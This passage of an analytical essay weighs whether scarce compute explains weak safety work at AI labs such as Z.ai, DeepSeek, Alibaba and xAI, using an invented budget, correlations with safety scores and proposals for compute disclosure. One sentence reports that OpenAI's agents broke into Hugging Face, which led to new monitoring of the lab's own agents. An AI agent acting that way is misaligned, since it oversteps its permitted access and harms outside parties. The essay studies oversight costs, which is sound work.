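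People are the larger expense. Someone has to build the simulated networks, write the biology questions and judge the answers. Anthropic used nine biologists and two chemists on one model. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years and can reuse its tests, which a single lab starting from nothing can't do. A lab can also bring in outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Prices for this kind of work are hard to find.

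Monitoring a lab's own agents is different because it uses a lot of chips. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

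### A budget for a lab of Z.ai's size

Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025. The budget below is invented but uses published figures where they exist. It assumes five releases a year and a hundred rounds of refusal training. Each release gets a hundred times as much testing as AISI's two hacking tests, to allow for other dangers and repeated attempts, and the same amount again for hijacking. The budget also assumes that monitoring covers a quarter of research compute, alignment research gets 2%, and each employee costs $200,000 a year.

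| Work | Compute per year | Staff | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content tests | Under $10,000 | 5 | More products and languages |
| Refusal training | $0.8 million | 10 | More releases |
| Tests and training against hijacking | $0.4 million | 5 | More releases |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | $0.4 million | 15 | More releases |
| Monitoring the lab's own agents | $10.8 million | 5 | More research compute |
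| Alignment research | $4.3 million | 10 | The lab's ambition |

The work in the first four rows needs about $1.7 million of compute, or 0.8% of Z.ai's research compute spending, and $7 million in salaries. Monitoring and alignment research need $15.1 million of compute, nine times as much. Even if the compute estimates for the first four rows are five times too low, a lab with Z.ai's chips would still have enough compute for that work.

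The costs in these rows are roughly fixed for each model, although a larger model costs more per token to test. Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget. The same $8.7 million program would equal 0.2% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute spending. The figure is 4% for Z.ai and 6% for MiniMax. But most of this disadvantage comes from having less money to pay people, and American chip rules don't restrict hiring.

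Monitoring uses a fixed share of the compute being monitored, so a small lab loses the same percentage as a large one. The loss may still hurt the small lab more, because it can't rent more chips to run the experiments it gives up. Monitoring is therefore the part of safety work that a compute shortage could most plausibly displace.

The cost of delaying a release is harder to estimate. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai sold about $20 million of model access a month and kept about a quarter of that as gross profit. Holding back a new model for a month should therefore cost less than $5 million in gross profit, since the old model keeps selling. The greater risk is that customers switch to a competitor and don't come back.

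### Where the 5% figure comes from

The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) allocates 50% of a leading lab's compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan labels these shares "Assumed", so the 5% isn't evidence of how much compute labs actually devote to safety.

The closest real figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety accounted for about 6% of its research and development compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) notes that the estimate covered only July 13 to 20, and Gan adds that it relied on best-effort labels. Because the 6% is a share of research and development compute only, the comparable figure in Gan's scenario is 9%, or 5 of the 55 points that go to research of either kind. Anthropic's share was therefore lower than the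 one Gan assumes.

6% of Z.ai's research compute would be $13 million, and 9% would be $20 million. The invented budget of $16.8 million falls between them. Gan also cites a 2024 article in which Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Z.ai's research compute alone would be $72 million.

A share of compute also doesn't tell us how much safety it buys. Gan assumes that a lab learns about safety at a rate of:

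y = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety, and y is 1 at the assumed share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% raises the rate by only a fifth, and cutting it to zero only halves it, because a lab still learns something from studying the models it has in use. If the formula were right, a lab with little safety compute would be less far behind than its budget suggests. But the formula is also an assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown, because nobody has measured how much danger it removes.

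### Whether automation is lowering the cost

AI systems can now do some research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, a system that can do well-defined tasks that might take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can also work on safety or alignment. At Anthropic, AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute in the same July week.

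Automation makes sense for building tests because it replaces salaries with tokens. At the price AISI paid for GLM-5.2, the cost of one employee in the budget above would buy about 435 billion tokens. DeepSeek could adapt the agents that already build its coding tasks to produce tests of refusals or hijacking, and have people check a sample.

There is little evidence so far that AI automation has made safety work cheaper for constrained labs. The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic measure how much AI contributes to research in general, not what a finished safety evaluation costs. OpenAI warns that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress won't keep pace with the amount of code its staff write. Automation also speeds up capability research, which makes the chips a lab would have to move to safety more valuable. Automation should help work that is short of people more than work that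 is short of compute.

### Comparing compute with safety scores

If scarcity is the main cause of thin safety work, developers with more compute should score better on the AI Safety Index, which depends heavily on what companies publish. The table lists the scores of the five large American developers alongside their compute in H100-equivalents, taken from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). For xAI at the end of 2025, the documentation lists 635,000 and Epoch's explorer lists 615,000, but the developers' ranking by compute is the same with either figure.

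| Developer | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 (90% range) | Safety score, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 2.28 | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 2.01 | C to C |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 2.66 | C+ to C+ |
| Meta | 248,000 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 1.32 | D to D+ |
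| xAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | 0.65 | D to F |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of developers and d is the difference between a developer's two ranks. OpenAI is first in compute and second in safety, Google DeepMind is second in compute and third in safety, and Anthropic is third in compute and first in safety. Meta is fourth in both, and xAI is fifth in both. The squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

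With only five developers, a correlation of 0.7 or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time (in 14 of the 120 possible orderings). Leaving out xAI reduces the correlation to 0.4. Leaving out Meta as well makes it −0.5, because Anthropic had the least compute of the remaining three and the highest score.

The ranking of labs by compute is also uncertain. Values within Epoch's 90% ranges can produce rankings that give any result from 0 to 1, though some of these rankings are more likely than others. The ranking from the end of 2024, when labs were doing some of the work that was later graded, gives 0.3.

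The most informative comparison is between Anthropic and xAI. They had almost the same amount of compute at the end of 2024, yet in 2026 Anthropic had the best score of the nine companies in the Index and xAI had a failing grade. xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions as its compute grew. Epoch estimates that it had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents available by mid-2026, excluding capacity it rented to Anthropic. All five developers at least tripled their compute during 2025, but only Meta's grade rose.

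None of these five companies is short of compute by the standards of DeepSeek or Z.ai, so scarcity might matter only below a level that all five exceed. Adding the other four companies in the Index raises the correlation to 0.83 if Alibaba ranks sixth in compute and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral tie for last. A correlation that high would rarely occur by chance. But the four added companies also differ from the American ones in their regulators, their reliance on open weights and how much they usually publish, so we can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of these other differences.

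### Alibaba and the start-ups

Alibaba is a better comparison because it has the same regulator as Z.ai and DeepSeek and also releases open-weight models, but has a large cloud business and much more money. If compute were decisive, Alibaba should score well above both. It scored clearly higher than DeepSeek but almost the same as Z.ai, and all three got an F for risk assessment. Alibaba hadn't published a safety framework either.

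Alibaba did better at research, with four papers that counted toward the Index while the start-ups had none. The Future of Life Institute also credits it with two layers of safety work, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and one in the company's security team. This fits the budget above fairly well, since more resources seem to have led to some research, which needs experiments, but not to the published tests and rules that mainly need staff and a decision to produce them.

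The near tie with Z.ai is weak evidence, because Z.ai's survey answers helped its own grade and may have affected Alibaba's. Alibaba also has many other uses for its chips, and nobody outside the company knows how many its model team gets.

### Other explanations

Founders' beliefs are the most obvious explanation for the contrast between Anthropic and xAI, but this explanation is hard to disprove. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, largely out of concern about safety. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and in its advice to Mistral it criticizes leaders who "consistently" downplay the risks of frontier AI. Founders' public statements are a poor guide to how their companies will act. Elon Musk signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. The belief that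 matters is how much safety is worth compared with speed, and outsiders mostly infer that from the company's behavior, which is what the belief is supposed to explain.

Company age matches the failing grades better than compute does. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and the other six are older. xAI has far more compute than Z.ai, which didn't fail. A young company may not have had time to hire safety staff and write procedures. But Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, when it was two years old, so a young company can do this if it cares enough.

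Small safety teams could be a bigger obstacle than scarce chips. Z.ai's Safety Center has at least ten technical staff, compared with the 50 people in the invented budget. A lab with so few people may assign them all to jailbreaks and filters, which cause problems every day, leaving nobody to design a biology test. But team size is partly a choice. xAI could have paid for a much larger team with a tiny fraction of what it spent on chips.

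Regulation explains why Chinese labs test political content so carefully, but not why Z.ai scores higher than DeepSeek under the same rules. It also doesn't explain why Mistral came last despite operating under the strictest rules for frontier models. However, the EU's heaviest duties may not apply to many of Mistral's models, so its ranking is weak evidence about the effect of strict rules.

Compute scarcity and open-weight release overlap as explanations for thin safety work, because open-weight release is partly a consequence of scarcity. A lab that publishes its model because it can't serve everyone itself has less reason to build filters and monitoring, which don't cover downloaded copies. Scarcity could therefore reduce safety work even if the lab doesn't divert any compute from it. However, open release doesn't rule out careful testing, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. xAI's grade also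 shows that a developer with plenty of compute can still neglect safety.

Distance from the frontier helps explain changes over time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, and Moonshot said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability. Both companies acted as their models became more dangerous and while chips were still scarce. If a lack of compute had been the main obstacle, we would expect them to have waited until they had more. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since the British and American institutes had published their findings on Kimi K3 in July. The change was limited, though, because GLM-5.3 still refused none of the requests in *CyberDualEval*.

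### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would come from watching the same lab as its compute changes, because its founders, country and release policy mostly stay the same. The American rule on rented chips may provide such a case. Once it takes full effect in February 2027, labs that depend on foreign capacity could lose much of their compute while those using chips in China lose less. The effect of scarcity would then be roughly:

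(change in safety work at labs that lost compute) − (change at labs that didn't)

Suppose labs of the first kind publish results from ten safety tests per model before the rule takes full effect and six afterward, while the other labs go from ten to nine. The estimated effect would be −4 − (−1) = −3 tests per model. Researchers would need to choose in advance which tests to count. The rule could also affect safety work by delaying releases or making the models less capable.

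DeepSeek is a different test case, because it now has plenty of money but still can't freely buy the best American chips. If a lack of money and staff was holding back its safety work, its next major model should come with published tests for dangerous capabilities, since it can now hire people to run them. If the tests are still missing, a lack of money won't explain it, and neither will a lack of compute, because the tests need little.

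Disclosed compute budgets would show what labs give up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and the company plans to let independent evaluators check its figures. Z.ai and MiniMax have already disclosed their research compute spending to investors, so adding a figure for safety would be a small step. If Z.ai devoted 6% of its research compute to safety, it would match Anthropic's share in that July week despite having far fewer chips. If it devoted 0.5%, the reason could be scarcity or indifference, and only a change in its compute supply could help distinguish them.

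Labs would first have to agree on what counts as safety work. Reinforcement learning that stops an agent from deleting files makes the agent both safer and easier to sell, so two labs doing identical work could report very different safety shares. Labs also may not yet keep the necessary accounts. Gan points out that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and assesses it as a whole, not by workload.

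Giving outsiders access wouldn't necessarily make the details public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A constrained lab with a few hard-won engineering tricks would have even more reason to insist on the same terms. But it could publish a single percentage for safety, checked by an outsider, without revealing those tricks.
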